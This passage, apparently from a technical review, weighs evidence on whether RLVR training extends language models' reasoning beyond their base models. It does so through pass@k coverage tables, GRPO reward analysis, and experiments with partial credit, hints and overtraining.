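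That is a good reason to take the base model's successes seriously, but it doesn't show that training added nothing. A benchmark score doesn't show which questions changed, so a model that gains ten questions and loses twenty gets the same score as one that only loses ten. Pass@256 also barely rises when a model improves on questions that the base model solves occasionally. A question with s = 0.02 already contributes 0.99, so raising s to 0.9 adds almost nothing.

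Some of the base model's successes may also be lucky. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. But one of the two solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the answer is 73. The base model sets up the right equation, but it adds the four group sizes to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, so the response is still some evidence of ability, but a strict grader would reject it.

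The claim that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning also has little support. Yue and colleagues found that, on two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses a fairly high probability per token. Two problems are too few to establish the claim for RLVR in general, especially for questions the base model never solved.

### Questions gained and questions lost

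For each trained model and its base, Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted the questions that both solved at least once, that only one solved, and that neither solved. Both models in a pair had the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics question and up to 16,384 on some other tasks. OLMo and its base had 256 attempts.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
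| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, because a question whose small s has not changed is equally likely to get its one success before or after training. Luck can't explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could easily explain the Phi model's 23 losses against 16 gains. Some of the gains in every row are probably luck as well.

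Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts at the hard graph-colouring puzzles, which its base model solved 12% of the time. On the leg-counting problems, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its base model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the base model reached 40%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained two versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems. They trained one with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR version solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts per problem, the RLVR version solved 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the fine-tuned version 66.9%. Across six benchmarks, coverage fell on four after RLVR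 and on none after supervised fine-tuning.

A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning can show the model solutions it would almost never sample, while RLVR trains only on the model's own attempts. The MATH-Beyond results fit this explanation, since the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved by far the largest share of the problems their base models had failed.

### Why a batch of failures teaches nothing

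Many of these experiments use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO, which judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, each attempt gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of all the r in the group

Most versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. With one success in eight, the average reward is 0.125, so before this division the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

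When s, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is small, training often produces no correct answer to the question. With eight attempts on each of 20 passes through the training set, a question with s = 0.001 gets 160 attempts, and there is an 85% chance that all of them are wrong. Training on other questions may still make this one easier, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

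A model can start learning from a single success, so anything that makes successes more frequent can help. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 1/4. The chance of a complete solution is then about one in a million. If the verifier gives credit for each correct step, one attempt in four is rewarded for the first step, and the model can learn the steps in order. Alternatively, someone can write the first five steps into the prompt, and about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. Once the model has learned to finish reliably from there, only the first five steps remain uncertain. Its chance of solving the whole problem without the hint is then about one in 1,000, and training can continue without it.

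### Programs learned after a long plateau

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to teach a model a task it had never been seen to do. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so it could not have been in any model's earlier training, and explained it in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject all others.

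Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only perfect programs made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Programs that passed every test remained very rare.
2. From then on, only a program that passed every test earned a reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

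The trained model also solved unseen test puzzles, so it had not memorised answers. Rare successes could have kept training going through the long plateau, because each step used 768 attempts. Even at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps.

The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success probability on these puzzles is below about 1 in 4,300, with 95% confidence. Training raised that probability to almost 1. Yue and colleagues accepted 128 attempts as a fair test on several of their own benchmarks, so by their standard the model gained a new ability.

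The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stopped rising, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with the right kind of puzzle. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds were about equally difficult.

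Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, report a similar result for models that read images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to write the moves through a pictured maze. On mazes of five or more steps, its success rate stayed at or near zero with up to 1,024 attempts. After training that gave credit for each correct move from the start, it solved some mazes of six and seven steps, although it had trained only on mazes of up to five.

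Shen and colleagues infer that valid solutions were absent from the base model, but their own numbers suggest that it was making a systematic mistake, perhaps in the number of moves or the way it wrote them. There are only 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to write five moves, so a program that wrote five random moves would have about a 63% chance of solving a five-step maze at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that does worse than that must be making some systematic mistake. Training may have corrected it as well as teaching the model to plan a route, so their result is weaker evidence of a new ability than the Manufactoria result.

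### Training from part of a solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried the other remedy, starting some attempts partway through a known solution. They collected hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a reference solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained on every problem both with and without the opening in the prompt. Only the model's own continuations earned rewards, so it never had to imitate the reference text.

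The table compares this with plain RLVR and with imitation of the full solutions. None of the tests included hints. HMMT is a school mathematics contest, usually considered harder than the AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| RLVR on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
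| The same, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| RLVR on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |

Hints helped, but plain RLVR on the hard problems achieved most of the gain without them. Many of these problems were in fact within reach, because a filter of 128 failures lets through many problems with a small positive s. The base model was right on 0.6% of fresh attempts (first row). At that rate, eight attempts at each of 256 problems produce about a dozen successes, enough for learning to begin.

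The hard-problem scores were measured on problems used in training, so the model may have memorised some final answers. On HMMT, which doesn't have this weakness, adding hints raised pass@1 by 6.8 points over plain RLVR when the training set contained only hard problems, and by 3.4 points when it also contained easy ones.

Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint still helps when the hint is gone because a model that restates and rechecks the given steps learns to reach similar intermediate results by itself. To test this, they told the model during training to continue without repeating any of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

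The imitation row conflicts with the finding of Wu, Xuan and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning preserves or widens coverage. Qu and colleagues blame the style of the reference solutions, which differs greatly from the model's own long reasoning. Whether imitation brings new answers within reach therefore seems to depend on how easily the model can learn from the examples.

### Why coverage shrinks

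RLVR often lowers coverage, even if it can teach new tasks. Three explanations focus on how training effort is divided between easy and hard questions.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most training updates are useless for coverage. The slope of pass@k with respect to s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is k(1 − s)^(k − 1). At k = 256, the slope is 256 when s is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when s is 1/8. Once a question has produced one success in eight attempts, further training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but still concentrates the model's probability on fewer ways of solving it. In their main run, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

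They then trained only on questions the model had failed in all eight current attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, whereas training only on questions with many successes tended to lower it. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so they gave each wrong attempt a fixed reward of −1. This shifts probability from the sampled mistakes to all other outputs, including any correct solution.

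Much of the gain may come from questions the model could already solve occasionally. If a question has s = 0.05, the model fails all eight attempts 66% of the time but would almost certainly solve it within 256. The result also comes from only one training run per method.

Yuan and colleagues looked for new abilities more directly by following 265 questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After ordinary RLVR, the model solved 38 of them at least once in 256 attempts. It also lost 152 of the 711 questions the base model had solved, failing them in all 256 attempts. They calculated how often luck alone would produce such changes. If s has not changed and two batches of 256 contain one success between them, that success falls in the second batch half the time. Five successes would all fall in the second batch only 3% of the time. Just three of the 38 gains had five or more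 successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Ordinary RLVR clearly made some questions harder for the model in this test, but the evidence that it brought new ones within reach is much weaker.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the losses to questions that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Updates from other questions keep changing the shared weights, and the rare correct solutions may disappear before training reinforces them. To prevent this, the paper's method samples eight answers to each question from the base model. If all eight are wrong, it replaces the usual reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities on that question. Averaged over three runs, this raised pass@256 after training from 68.3%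 to 73.0% and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%.

In a separate analysis, the number of these rarely solved questions lost in training fell from 654 to 91. However, the paper also gives a total of only 201 losses among all questions under ordinary training, so the 654 and the 201 can't refer to the same set of questions.

The two remedies treat the hardest questions in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues train on them and skip the easy ones, while the other method keeps the model's behaviour on them from changing and continues training on the easy ones. Both protected coverage, so rewarding easy questions doesn't have to reduce it. Coverage seems to fall when training on easy questions changes the model's behaviour on hard ones. Qu and colleagues saw this interference directly when adding 1,000 easy problems to the training set cut pass@1 on the hard problems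 from 13.6% to 2.2%. Hints restored it to 14.0%.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, predict that longer training can reverse the loss of coverage. They show that the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability, so the probability of a rare but better token hardly changes at first. Training instead favors good tokens that are already common, which shrinks coverage. Once those tokens are nearly certain, their probabilities grow more slowly, and an occasional success with the rare token can begin to raise its probability.

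The checkpoints published so far give this only limited support. In a run by Wu, Xuan and colleagues on olympiad problems, the number of gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. The run by Yue and colleagues also got worse throughout. The Manufactoria model improved suddenly after a long plateau, but it was trained on only one kind of puzzle, so training could not shift towards easier kinds. A second stage may exist but come too late in ordinary mixed training to matter.

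### When a rare answer counts as new

Suppose training raises s on a question from one in a million to one in two. In one sense, this is only sharpening. The correct response already had a positive probability, as nearly every response does under sampling without a cut-off, and training multiplied its odds by a million. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 is the same kind of change, but it multiplies the odds by only 81. For a user, though, the first change is a new ability, because a thousand attempts would almost surely have failed before training, and now two are usually enough.

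| Meaning of "new" | From 0.000001 to 0.5 | From 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was strictly unreachable before | No | No |
| 1,000 attempts would almost surely have missed it before | Yes | No |
| A single attempt would probably have missed it before | Yes | Yes |

Under the strictest meaning of "out of reach", RLVR can almost never teach a model anything new, whatever the experiments find. The debate doesn't depend on that meaning, because both sides define reach for a limited number of attempts. Yue and colleagues judge the base model by what it solves in 128 to 1,024 attempts. Yao and colleagues say training has expanded a model's reach when the probability of a correct choice rises above 1/k, where k is the number of attempts allowed. Under these standards, the two sides disagree about less than their papers' titles suggest.

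They largely agree that ordinary RLVR on mixed problems raises pass@1 and often lowers coverage at large k. Even Yuan and colleagues, who argue that RLVR can teach new things, report a net loss of 114 questions out of 976 in their standard run. But in the Manufactoria experiment, RLVR with partial credit took a model from no success in 128 attempts per puzzle to near-certain success. This refutes the general claim that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model. It is compatible with the narrower claim that Yue and colleagues make about current methods, which they say need better exploration and longer training.

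We don't yet know whether the balance of gains and losses improves in much larger training runs, since the largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters. We also don't know how small s was, before training, for the questions that a model gained. If it was 1 in 10,000, training could have found a complete solution by luck and reinforced it. If it was 1 in 10³⁰, training could not have found one by luck and must have built the solution from parts that the model could already produce. Importance sampling might distinguish these cases, but the upper limit of 1 in 4,300 on s for the Manufactoria puzzles is consistent with both.
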